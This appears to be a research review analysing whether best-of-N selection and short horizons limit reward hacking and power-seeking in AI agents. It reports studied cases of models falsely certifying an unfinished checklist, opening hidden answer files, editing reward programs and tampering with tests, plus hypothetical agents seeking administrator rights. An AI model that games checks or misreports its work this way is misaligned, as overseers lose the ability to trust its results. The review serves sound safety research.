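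Huang and colleagues' bound on best-of-N implies that, apart from constants and logarithms, the best N is (C/ε)^(2/3), where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the scorer's typical error on base outputs. If the error is an eighth as large, the best N is four times as large. Beyond the best N, the guarantee gets worse. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about a quarter of √C·ε, however many samples it draws, because a scorer with that much error doesn't contain enough information.

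The experiments tested large pools on GSM8K (primary-school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MATH (competition problems). The pools for each prompt came from about 20,000 generated answers. The table shows the change in accuracy when best-of-8,192 replaces a single draw from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
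|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% ± 1.1 | −5.6% ± 5.5 | +3.3% ± 4.0 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% ± 1.1 | +7.6% ± 6.1 | +15.4% ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% ± 1.0 | +25.4% ± 6.1 | +41.7% ± 4.4 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +16.2% ± 6.4 | +21.7% ± 4.2 |

Best-of-8,192 applies 13 bits of selection, far more than most users would, and only the weakest scorer made answers clearly worse than the base model's. With the other three, it still beat a single draw on every task. Some of these results may be below a peak at a smaller N, but that would only mean a smaller improvement over the base model. So strong selection isn't enough to cause harm when the scorer is fairly accurate, at least on questions with a single correct answer.

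Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, sets the strength of selection separately from the number of samples. It gives zero weight to outputs below a certain score and weights the rest only in proportion to how far they exceed it. With the best setting for each task, the weakest scorer's result on GSM8K improved from −5.6% to +0.9%. With Llama-RM, the method made almost no difference on any task. With Armo-RM, it beat best-of-N by about five points on MMLU and MATH, but the MMLU gap is within the margins of error and the MATH gap only slightly exceeds them.

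Sriraman and Block judge best-of-N by its win rate and reach a more favourable verdict, though their paper is purely theoretical. Suppose the goal is to match a policy that picks evenly among the best 5% of base outputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the loss is N·ε + (1 − N/20) for N up to 20, where ε is the share of pairs that the scorer misorders. Each extra draw adds ε to the bound and subtracts 0.05, so more draws improve the bound only if the scorer misorders fewer than 5% of pairs. Beyond N = 20, extra draws only add error.

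So their finding that best-of-N is close to optimal holds only for a well-chosen N. They also prove that a low misordering rate gives no general guarantee about expected reward, because a scorer can order almost every pair correctly and still give the highest score to a rare, disastrous response.

### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

A scorer is most reliable on answers like those it saw in training, and large pools turn up unusual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of ordinary answers. When the network's prediction for a new answer is far off, that answer is probably unusual, so they lower its score.

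They sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with N from 1 to 512 and used the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST scorer. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, so the other two tasks test whether it works on unfamiliar material. BigBench-Hard is a set of varied reasoning problems.

| Accuracy: peak → at N = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
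| Scorer with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, with a horizon of one answer, nine bits of selection (best-of-512) eliminated nearly all of the accuracy. These figures measure the drop from peak accuracy, so they show that more selection past the peak lowered accuracy, but not how best-of-512 compares with a single draw. The penalty reduced the damage considerably but did not prevent all of it. Yu and colleagues say accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with N under the penalty, but their own figures show it falling by 1.5 points.

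The last row of the table shows that, on the two harder tasks, ignoring the scorer and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked better than using the scorer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to superficial biases in the scorer, which dominate when problems are much harder than those it was trained on. The result also fits the explanation that best-of-N is safer because of the base model, since typical answers were safer to return than highly rated ones.

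One of their examples shows how ordinary such a hack can be. A word problem asked for the difference between two people's loads of laundry, and the correct answer was 100 pounds. The answer that the scorer ranked first among 1,000 set out several numbered steps, but it mixed up two of the people and concluded that the difference was 50. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. Writing a long explanation with a mistake in it takes no planning, so shortening the horizon would not prevent it.

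### Light and heavy tails

How quickly hacking grows with N depends on how extreme the scorer's errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true value plus error. The error has a heavy tail if very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as large gains and losses do in financial markets, and a light tail otherwise.

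A limit on KL divergence gives no protection when error is heavy-tailed. For any target score and any limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit while its true value stays close to the base model's. Such a policy makes outputs with enormous errors slightly more common. For example, if errors above x have probability 1/x², then errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million and average 20,000. A policy that raises their total probability to 0.1% adds about 20 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Because of the ratio cap, best-of-N would need at least 100,000 draws to make those outputs as common. When error is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average score can rise.

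Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only the outputs that score above a threshold, which is closer to best-of-N. As the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the remaining outputs returns to the base average if the error is independent of true value and has a heavy enough tail. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no ceiling, the average true value grows without limit.

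A small example shows the difference. Half of a model's answers are correct and have a true value of 1, and the other half have a value of 0. Each answer's score is its true value plus an error that is independent of correctness. In the light-tailed case, the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x². The table gives the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores.

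| Answers kept | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 1/4 | 79% | 72% |
| Top 1/20 | 90% | 61% |
| Top 1/100 | 95% | 55% |
| Top 1/10,000 | 99% | 50.5% |

When the scoring error has a heavy tail, the top-scoring answers are those with huge errors in their scores, and the extra point for being correct hardly affects which answer is chosen. Mild selection still helps, but strong selection brings no improvement. It does no harm either, since the share of correct answers never falls below 50%.

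If the scorer's errors are independent of true value, best-of-N can't do worse on average than a single draw, no matter how heavy-tailed the errors are. A better answer is as likely as a worse one to get an error in its favor, and it starts with a higher true value, so it is at least as likely to be selected. Selection can make answers worse on average than the base model's only if the scorer tends to overrate bad answers more than good ones.

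The independence assumption probably fails in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They give an example in which light tails are not enough without independence. True value follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one point of the average and no errors on the rest. The scorer's errors average zero at every level of quality, but mediocre answers with large errors get almost all the highest scores, and true value again returns to the base average.

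They also examined two real reward models. Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Random samples rarely include the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-N with 1.7 million draws would raise the average far more at the same KL divergence.

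If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, the decline Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, and that high-error answers have features people actively dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used may have had them.

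### How much harm a small pool can do

A tampered patch is a clear case of dependent error, because it scores ten out of ten while being worse than an honest failure. The score can't exceed ten, so there is no heavy tail. Suppose one patch in 1,000 is tampered with, always wins, and has a true value of −5. The rest are honest, with true values that follow a standard normal distribution, and the scorer ranks them perfectly. The average true value of the selected patch is then:

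| N | Chance that a tampered patch wins | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.9 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

The benefit of drawing more responses grows slowly, roughly as the square root of log N, while the chance of a rare hack grows almost in proportion to N until a hack is likely. As a result, the programmer gets most of the benefit from the first sixteen draws, and the last several hundred cause most of the damage. This is the best argument for small pools, but it depends on tampering being rare in the base model.

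The evidence favours weak selection. All of these best-of-N experiments had a horizon of a single response, and several still found that quality fell as N rose. The short-horizon explanation can fairly be limited to multi-step hacks, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA doesn't prevent single-step ones. But with that limit, a short horizon can't be the reason to trust best-of-N with a chatbot's reply or a single patch.

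A small N limits how much more often such hacks get through, but it doesn't guarantee that selection helps. With the worst of Khalaf and colleagues' proxies, even choosing between two drafts lowered the average quality. The scorer's accuracy also matters a lot, since the best scorers in Huang and colleagues' tests still improved on the base model when choosing among thousands of drafts. A developer can't find the right N from proxy scores alone, because they keep rising after true quality has started to fall. The developer also needs true scores for enough answers to include the rare ones that a large pool would select.

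## Does the bound hold when selection is repeated or scores are fed back?

The ratio cap of N applies to a single choice. If an agent picks among N commands at each of fifty steps, the caps multiply to N^50. If an agent sees its scores between attempts, its later attempts no longer come from the distribution that the cap refers to.

### How selection adds up over steps

Suppose a coding agent uses stepwise selection with N candidate commands per step. The cap holds at every step relative to the base distribution for that step, given everything that has happened so far:

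P_selected(command | history) ≤ N · P_base(command | history).

The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its commands and of the computer's responses. The responses are equally likely with or without selection, so they cancel when we compare the two. Over T steps, this leaves

P_selected(run) ≤ N^T · P_base(run),

or T·log2 N bits. Adding up the runs of a given kind, such as all those in which the agent gets into the test server, gives the same bound for the whole kind.

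Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) prove a more general version in *SPoRt*. If a new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as a trusted policy does, its chance of breaking a safety rule within T steps is at most α^T times that of the trusted policy. They tested the bound on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. The trusted policy failed at most 0.9% of the time, and the bound for the new policy reached 100% when α was about 1.25. Best-of-2 has an α of 2, so over 21 steps the bound is 2^21, or about two million, times the trusted policy's failure rate. To guarantee that best-of-2 fails less than 1% of the time on this task, the trusted policy's failure rate would have to be below about one in 200 million.

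The robot failed far less often than the bound allowed. In 1,000 test runs at each setting, the estimated upper limit on its failure rate stayed near 2.5% as α rose to 1.25. For a policy trained under the constraint, the limit was still 2.5% at an α of 100. A policy trained without regard to the hazard became much more dangerous over the same range. So the bound can be extremely loose, but how loose depends on whether the optimization favours the harmful behaviour.

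### A run of 99th-percentile actions

Choosing 100 actions that each rank at the 99th percentile is very different from following a policy that ranks at the 99th percentile. Suppose the actions have independent, standard normal scores that add up. The total over 100 actions then has a standard deviation of 10, so a 99th-percentile run totals about 23. A run in which every action is at the 99th percentile totals about 233, or 23 standard deviations above the average.

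Nobody in the base distribution makes a top-1% choice a hundred times in a row. A run that does may still be harmless, as when a strong chess player finds an excellent move every turn, but we can no longer infer much about its safety from evidence that ordinary runs are safe. Taylor's guarantee is useless here because it only caps expected harm at 100^100 times that of the base distribution.

One way to avoid this is to quantilize the whole policy. This works for any finite Markov decision process, a model of a task in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. The hidden harm is modeled as an unknown penalty that adds up from step to step. The designer looks for the highest-reward policy whose expected penalty stays within a fixed multiple of the base policy's, whatever the penalty turns out to be. A computer can find this policy in polynomial time, so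 the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

But the calculation has to cover the whole task, so although it keeps selection weak, it needs a long horizon. It also needs a model of the task small enough to compute with, and nobody has one for a coding agent on a real server.

### The same budget, spent in two ways

Suppose two coding agents can each sample 800 commands for a 50-step task. One makes 16 complete runs and keeps the run whose final repository passes the most tests. The other makes a single run, and at each step an overseer picks the command that looks most useful from 16 candidates before the agent executes any of them.

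| | Whole-trajectory selection by outcome | Stepwise selection by immediate approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled commands | 16 runs × 50 steps = 800 | 50 steps × 16 candidates = 800 |
| Number of choices | 1 | 50 |
| Maximum selection | 4 bits | 200 bits |
| Horizon | The whole task | One command |
| Should be safer if safety comes from | Weak selection | A short horizon |

The two explanations rank these agents in opposite order. On paper, the gap in selection is 200 bits, a factor of about 10^60, but whether it matters depends on the hack.

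In this example, an agent has two possible hacks. The first rewrites the test file with a single command, which has a 0.01% probability at every step. The second takes five commands, each with a 1% probability at its own step if the agent has already issued the earlier ones. A run that contains a complete hack always gets a higher outcome score than one that doesn't.

| | One-command hack | Five-command hack |
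|---|---|---|
| One run without selection | 0.5% | 0.1 in a billion |
| Whole-trajectory best-of-16 | 7.7% | 1.6 in a billion |
| Stepwise best-of-16, overseer prefers all the hack's commands | 7.7% | 72,000 in a billion |
| Stepwise best-of-16, overseer prefers only the last one | 7.7% | 1.5 in a billion |

The one-command hack is equally likely under both methods, because each draws 800 commands and any of them could be the bad one. The extra 196 bits make no difference there, and they matter for the five-command hack only if the overseer also favours the preparatory commands. If the overseer is indifferent to the first four commands, each keeps its 1% probability. Selection then favours the hack only at the last command, so the stepwise agent's probability of completing it rises by about a factor of 16, the same as the other agent's. If the overseer ranks preparatory commands last, one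 is chosen only when all 16 candidates are preparatory, which almost never happens.

In this example, the horizon determines how much selection can work towards a multi-step hack. With a score that accounts for later consequences, selection can apply 4 bits to each of the five commands, or 20 in total. With a short-sighted score, only the last 4 bits work towards the hack. The two explanations are therefore less independent than they appear in the table of budgets. But a short-sighted overseer may also favor preparatory commands for innocent reasons, such as checking the server because it looks thorough. Stepwise selection can then apply all 20 bits towards the hack without anyone intending it.

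The 200-bit ceiling is also loose when the model has little choice. A command with a base probability of 90% can become at most 1.11 times as likely. At each step, selection can multiply a command's probability by at most N or 1/p, whichever is smaller, where p is the command's base probability. The limit for a whole run is the product of these factors. If 40 of the 50 commands have a base probability of 90% and the other ten have a base probability of 1%, the limit is 46 bits. The average shift, measured by KL divergence, is also below the ceiling. KL divergence adds up over steps, so fifty rounds of best-of-16 produce at most about 133 bits.

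### Stepwise selection on current agents

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested stepwise selection on 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions. A second model, which was better at such tasks, picked the action most likely to make progress before the agent ran any of them.

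Selection raised the success rate of the larger agent, K2-Horizon, from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. The smaller Qwen3.6 improved from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. Average run length fell from 65–70 turns to 34–41. At these lengths, the ceiling is about 80 bits for four candidates and a little over 100 for eight.

Even so, Bhandari and colleagues checked the runs for cheating and concluded that it did not explain the accuracy gains. This counts somewhat against treating the number of bits as a measure of danger. It is weaker evidence that a short horizon makes selection safer, since the selector was also a capable model instructed to look for real progress. Khattar and colleagues also used stepwise selection, but their robot arm's scores came from a simulator, and they reported reward hacking. The quality of the scorer may explain this difference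 better than the horizon does.

The selectors also tended to pick longer actions that chained several commands together, which is partly why the runs took fewer turns. Farquhar and colleagues' advice to keep each step small is harder to follow if the selector keeps choosing larger steps.

A theorem in the same paper shows why a useful selector tends to look beyond the next step. Stepwise selection improves the overall success rate if, on average, the agent succeeds more often after the selected actions than after its usual ones. An ideal selector therefore estimates how the rest of the task will go. If success means passing flawed tests, this selector would favour the command that opens the test server, for the same reason that a simulator-based score would. The selector in the experiment judged only what looked like progress, which is somewhere between immediate approval and a forecast of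 the outcome.

Developers have a practical reason to use stepwise selection anyway. Whole-trajectory selection needs a separate copy of the environment for each run, and Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own machine has only one. But stepwise selection generates 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as a plain run.

### What changes when the model sees its scores

Each draw in stepwise selection comes from the base distribution for the agent's current situation. In a feedback loop, the scores of earlier attempts become part of that situation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives a formal definition. If x is the task and π is the model, parallel sampling draws every attempt from π(y | x). Sequential refinement draws only the first attempt from π(y | x), and each later one from

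π(y | x, the previous attempt and its result).

The ratio cap compares best-of-N with π(y | x), and nothing limits how far the distribution over later attempts can be from π(y | x). A hack might have a probability of one in a million on the first attempt and one in two after an error message points to the test file. This can happen without any selection, if the user takes the last attempt.

A tester can restore the bound by treating a complete feedback loop as one output, but must then measure the hack rate with feedback on, because the rate for single attempts could be thousands of times too low.

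McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, measured this difference on models from 2024. In their main task, an expensive training run is already under way, and the user asks the model whether the pre-launch checklist is complete. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The model gets a reward of 1 if it certifies the list as complete and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, it sees the reward, reflects on how to do better and tries again with its earlier attempts in its context. The sequence ends when it succeeds.

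GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,240 independent attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 sequences with feedback. Zero in 10,240 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.03% per attempt. Even at that upper limit, ten independent attempts would include gaming only about 0.3% of the time, and reaching 2% would take about 70 attempts. Ten is an assumption, because the paper doesn't give the sequence length for this task. It gives lengths of 5 and 10 attempts for a companion experiment on several tasks.

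| Model | Independent attempts | Rate of gaming | Chance in ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,240 | 0% | at most about 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1,024 | 0.2% | about 2% |
| o1-mini | 256 | 1.1% | about 10% |

With feedback, the other models, including o1-preview, gamed the task in up to 97% of sequences. A model with o1-mini's single-attempt rate would need more than 300 independent attempts to reach 97%. The more capable models also found the hack after fewer reflections.

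Taking the first success out of ten attempts involves the same amount of selection whether the attempts are independent or linked, so the extra successes must come from what the model learned between attempts. It could have learned from the reward, its own reflections or just seeing what it had already tried, and the experiment did not separate these.

The tasks probably exaggerate the effect, as McKee-Reid and colleagues partly acknowledge. Only gaming earned a high reward, so every low score was evidence that an honest answer would not earn one. In most real work an honest solution also earns a high score, which would often end the loop before the model tried cheating. Even with feedback, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini succeeded without further training in the hardest task, where the hack was to edit the program that computes the reward.

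### When the scorer is in the loop too

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in a task where real improvement was possible. One model played both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and the author revised it. Three human experts per essay later rated all the versions by the same rubric.

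With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Each round produced one draft and none were discarded, so selection among drafts did not contribute to the gap.

Another copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came largely from the judge seeing the earlier rounds. This can't happen in ordinary best-of-N, where a fixed scorer rates every draft separately.

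The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when the author and judge both saw one earlier round, and when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them had more information than when both saw one. Pan and colleagues suspect that an author and judge with the same model and the same context misread the rubric in the same ways.

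They also describe a separate 2024 study, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement and the tweets became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the score did not measure, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and the humans were supposed to be measuring the same thing.

GPT-4 showed less of the problem than GPT-3.5, as human ratings of its essays rose again in the later rounds. In the checklist task, however, greater capability made the problem worse. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for MIRI, that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, so the improvement on essays is not a safe basis for predictions.

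### Feedback in more recent agents

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable hacks in text games. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered all the earlier ones. A hidden file contained the answer, and opening it counted as a hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all hacked in some of their 20 sequences, often only after several games. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this set-up.

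A late first hack is weak evidence that memory matters, because a model with a fixed chance of hacking in each game would often take several games to start. The repetition is stronger evidence, because independent games would show no such pattern. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding the file in each game and always uses it afterwards. Over ten games, it would hack in about 24% of them on average, compared with 5% if nothing carried over between games. In best-of-N, a hack found in one draft can't carry over to the others.

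Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, come closest to separating the effect of feedback from that of horizon. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to fix programs over several turns, and rewarded each new program only for its own pass rate on hidden tests. This made the training myopic in the same sense as MONA's, but the reward did not include an overseer's approval.

They then made the feedback misleading by swapping the expected outputs of two of the visible tests for each problem, so that a correct program would fail both. In each of up to eight turns, the model saw one failing test and could revise its program. All six models they tested lost accuracy over the turns, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it steadily improved when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to alternate between following a wrong test and following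 a right one.

The most common error in most models was deciding that they had misread the problem and starting to solve a different one. Explicit tricks, such as a special case that returned the wrong expected output, were rarer in most models. Most of this behavior was not deliberate cheating, but the altered programs still count as reward hacking.

Short-horizon training did not protect the models from this. After preliminary fine-tuning and short-horizon training, the number of such errors rose from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. Part of the increase may have occurred because the trained models wrote more correct programs, which bad feedback could then break. When Chen and colleagues added examples with misleading tests to the training data, the counts fell to 119 and 85. The model with the larger improvement then did slightly worse on an ordinary coding benchmark,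 apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

The coding agents in *SpecBench* had accurate feedback, but only from the visible tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores did not reliably shrink as the agents searched for longer, and in the worst tenth of cases it often grew. Longer search gave the agents more chances to find both real improvements and programs that merely fit the visible tests. The experiment combines feedback with selection over many steps, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

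In one case, repeated selection went along with less hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search in which AI agents rewrite the code of other agents. The score an agent optimizes while it works is separate from the score that guides the search. On speeding up GPU programs, a kind of task the search never used for selection, the original agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, while two later agents from its lineage hacked in 39% and 32%. The sample is small and nobody knows which rewrites were responsible, but the result shows that accumulated selection doesn't have to increase hacking.

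### Information, selection or horizon

The evidence from feedback loops favours information over the other two candidates. GPT-4o-mini's 2% is at least six times what selection from ten independent attempts could produce, and the essay experiment did not select among drafts. Horizon is harder to rule out because none of these experiments compared a short horizon with a long one. But a long horizon was not necessary for the checklist hack, which earned its reward within the same attempt, or for the result in *COBALT*, whose models were trained on rewards for the current turn only.

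A better test would give the same model ten attempts under each of four conditions: with no memory, with its earlier attempts but no scores, with the real scores, and with scores shuffled between attempts. If hacking rose only with the real scores, the model would be learning about the scorer. If it also rose with shuffled scores, the pressure to try something different would be enough to cause the increase. Repeating each condition with rewards for the current attempt only, and then for the whole sequence, would test the effect of the horizon.

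A developer who looks at the results of one batch, adds advice to the prompt and draws another batch has created a feedback loop. Selection within each batch can still make an output at most N times as likely as it was under that batch's prompt. But if the advice makes a hack 100 times as likely, picking the best of 16 new draws can make it up to 1,600 times as likely as it was under the original prompt.

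### Training on the selected outputs

Selection can also accumulate in the model's weights. In expert iteration, a developer samples many outputs, keeps those above a score threshold, fine-tunes the model on them and samples again from the new model. Each round changes the base distribution, so the next round's cap is relative to the changed distribution.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) train a model to produce in a single draw what best-of-N would have selected. They also repeat this process, updating the reference model as the model trains. Suppose the training is exact and no two outputs have the same score. The best of N draws then falls below quantile u of the original model's scores with probability u^N. If this becomes the new base distribution, the best of N draws from it falls below the same quantile with probability (u^N)^N = u^(N²). After M rounds the probability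 is u^(N^M), so the model behaves like best-of-N^M applied to the original model.

The ratio cap is therefore N^M, or M·log2 N bits, the same formula as for stepwise selection with rounds in place of steps. Best-of-1,024 takes 1,024 draws for every answer, but ten exact rounds of best-of-2 produce a model that gives equivalent answers in one draw. Forty-four rounds of best-of-2 would exceed the selection strength of best-of-ten-trillion, which LawrenceC thought nobody would ever run.

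Suppose a hack has a one-in-a-billion probability and always gets the top score. Its rate would grow as follows under repeated best-of-2.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | Hack rate of a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | one in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about one in a million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 0.1% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 66% |

Real training does not follow this table exactly. Selection can't directly make a hack more common if the hack never appears among the sampled outputs, and one this rare probably wouldn't appear in the early rounds. But a network trained on high-scoring outputs can start producing similar ones that it has never sampled, and the formula places no limit on that.

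Sessa and colleagues tested a practical version on Google's Gemma models, with one draw from the current model and two from the anchor for each prompt. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose throughout training, and the KL divergence did so roughly linearly. The exact formula also gives a linear rise, since each round of best-of-2 eventually adds about 0.69 nats.

They also prove that the best-of-N distribution is the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. The reward is the logarithm of the share of base outputs that score no higher than the given output, and the penalty's strength is 1/(N−1). They conjecture that this reward is harder to hack than an ordinary one, because it depends only on ranks and mainly discourages bad outputs. That might help when a scorer gives a few outputs absurdly high scores, but it wouldn't help against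 a tampered patch that gets full marks, because the patch is already at the top of the ranking.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning therefore differ partly in degree. The cap is low for a single round at small N, but repeating the procedure many times raises it until it is too high to be useful. Ordinary best-of-N is distinct because it starts from the same unchanged model each time.

McKee-Reid and colleagues combined training with feedback by running expert iteration on a series of tasks that reward gaming. They trained one version of GPT-4o-mini on successful single attempts and another on successes reached within five attempts with feedback. Both versions were allowed the same amount of generated text. The researchers then tested both on single attempts without feedback, including on the task in which the hack is to edit the reward program.

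The version trained on single attempts never edited the program. The version trained with feedback did so in two of three runs, though very rarely. The comparison is rough because two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early for lack of successful examples and so received less training. But the original GPT-4o-mini never edited the program in 10,240 single attempts, while some of the models trained with feedback did so even when given none. Running best-of-16 on one of those models would multiply its new rate, so the original model's 10,240 clean attempts would no longer be evidence about the risk.

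## Does weak selection or a short horizon limit power-seeking?

Gaining power is valuable mostly for what it makes possible later, whereas rewriting a test file raises one score and has little other use. People therefore usually associate power-seeking with long horizons, and the short-horizon explanation is strongest for this behavior.

### Why power needs time to pay off

Suppose a coding agent loses one point by getting administrator rights, because this delays the bug fix, and then gains an extra 0.1 points at every later step. If only the current step counts, the agent just loses the point. If ten later steps also count, the gains equal the loss. If the task has no end and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the later gains add up to 0.1·γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the one-point loss only if γ is above about 0.91.

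A selector with a short horizon therefore selects against the rights if they have an immediate downside, and neither for nor against them otherwise. A short horizon removes the pressure to seek power but doesn't create an aversion to it.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) bases a design on this argument. Its agent, BoMAI, works in a closed room and chooses actions only to maximize the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent's rewards are fixed before its actions can affect the outside world. Outside power is therefore useless to it, though it may still seek power inside the room. The agent's model of the world must also reflect this. An agent with a mistaken model might expect outside power to increase its reward, so BoMAI is only guaranteed to become unambitious eventually, as its model improves.

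Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that agents with short horizons seem more likely to give up a kind of power once they are done with it, while others would want to keep it. But Carlsmith expects demand for AI with long horizons, because people have long-term goals and will want help with tasks such as running factories. An AI might also tamper with whatever measures its horizon, for example by stopping and restarting its internal clock.

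### One choice with lasting effects

Suppose a company draws 16 business plans from a language model and keeps the one with the highest predicted profit over ten years. One possible plan is to buy the only factory that makes a part every competitor needs, then dictate terms to them. Although the company selects only once, the forecast includes the profits this control would bring years later. If 2% of the model's plans are like this and they always get the highest forecasts, best-of-16 returns one 28% of the time.

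If the company scored the same plans by profit in the first month, the factory would count as an enormous expense, and best-of-16 would almost never return a plan that includes it. The selector makes one choice in either case, so the difference comes from how long a period the score covers. The ratio cap still applies, but it gives little protection at a base rate of 2%.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post, recounts a conversation that reached a similar view. One speaker, John, thought the problem is that it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the ones that kill everyone. He thought people mistakenly attribute the problem to the AI that decides and acts, when the same difficulty applies to an "oracle" that only outputs plans.

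Picking the best of sixteen drafts is a very weak search by that standard, and the company's managers can read the winning plan and reject it. That review protects them against an obvious power grab, but it helps less if every step looks like ordinary business, such as buying a supplier.

### An argument from counting outcomes

One line of theory suggests that weak selection doesn't protect against power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a chooser can favour power without optimizing hard, as long as it is retargetable. This means that changing a setting, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

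Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game at a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two and a fruit is best in four. Whenever death is best, swapping its utility with that of either fruit gives a goal for which survival is best. Turner and Tadepalli treat survival as a form of power because it keeps more outcomes possible.

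In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of the result for seven decision rules. These include choosing the best outcome, satisficing (picking at random among outcomes that are good enough), and even choosing the worst outcome. They also include the two procedures at issue here, choosing the best of k random outcomes and quantilizing.

The theorem concerns a finite set C of available outcomes, which may be lotteries over more basic ones. Let A be the outcomes available without power and B those that require it. The assumptions are:

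- B contains n copies of A. For each copy, some swap of the basic outcomes turns A into that copy and leaves the other copies unchanged as sets.
- Each of these swaps also leaves C as a whole unchanged.
- For best-of-k, the k candidates are independent draws from the uniform distribution over C, with ties broken at random.
- For quantilizing, the base distribution is also uniform over C.

The theorem concerns all the versions of a utility function that can be made by reassigning its values among the basic outcomes. For any utility function, the versions that make the rule more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1.

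This is a count of goals, not the probability of power-seeking under any one goal, and designers don't choose goals by randomly permuting utilities. If a scorer only runs ten tests, for instance, its score doesn't depend on most of what could happen afterwards. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon pose an existential risk.

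### Why two draws can be enough

Suppose an agent's task can end in 100 ways, of which 10 are possible with ordinary access and 90 only with administrator rights, and a goal is any ranking of the 100. With a uniform base distribution, best-of-2 draws two outcomes at random and keeps the higher-ranked one, which is just one bit of selection. Even if a goal ranks all 10 ordinary outcomes at the top, best-of-2 returns one of them only when at least one draw is ordinary, which has probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. So for every possible goal, the agent ends with administrator rights at least 81% of the time.

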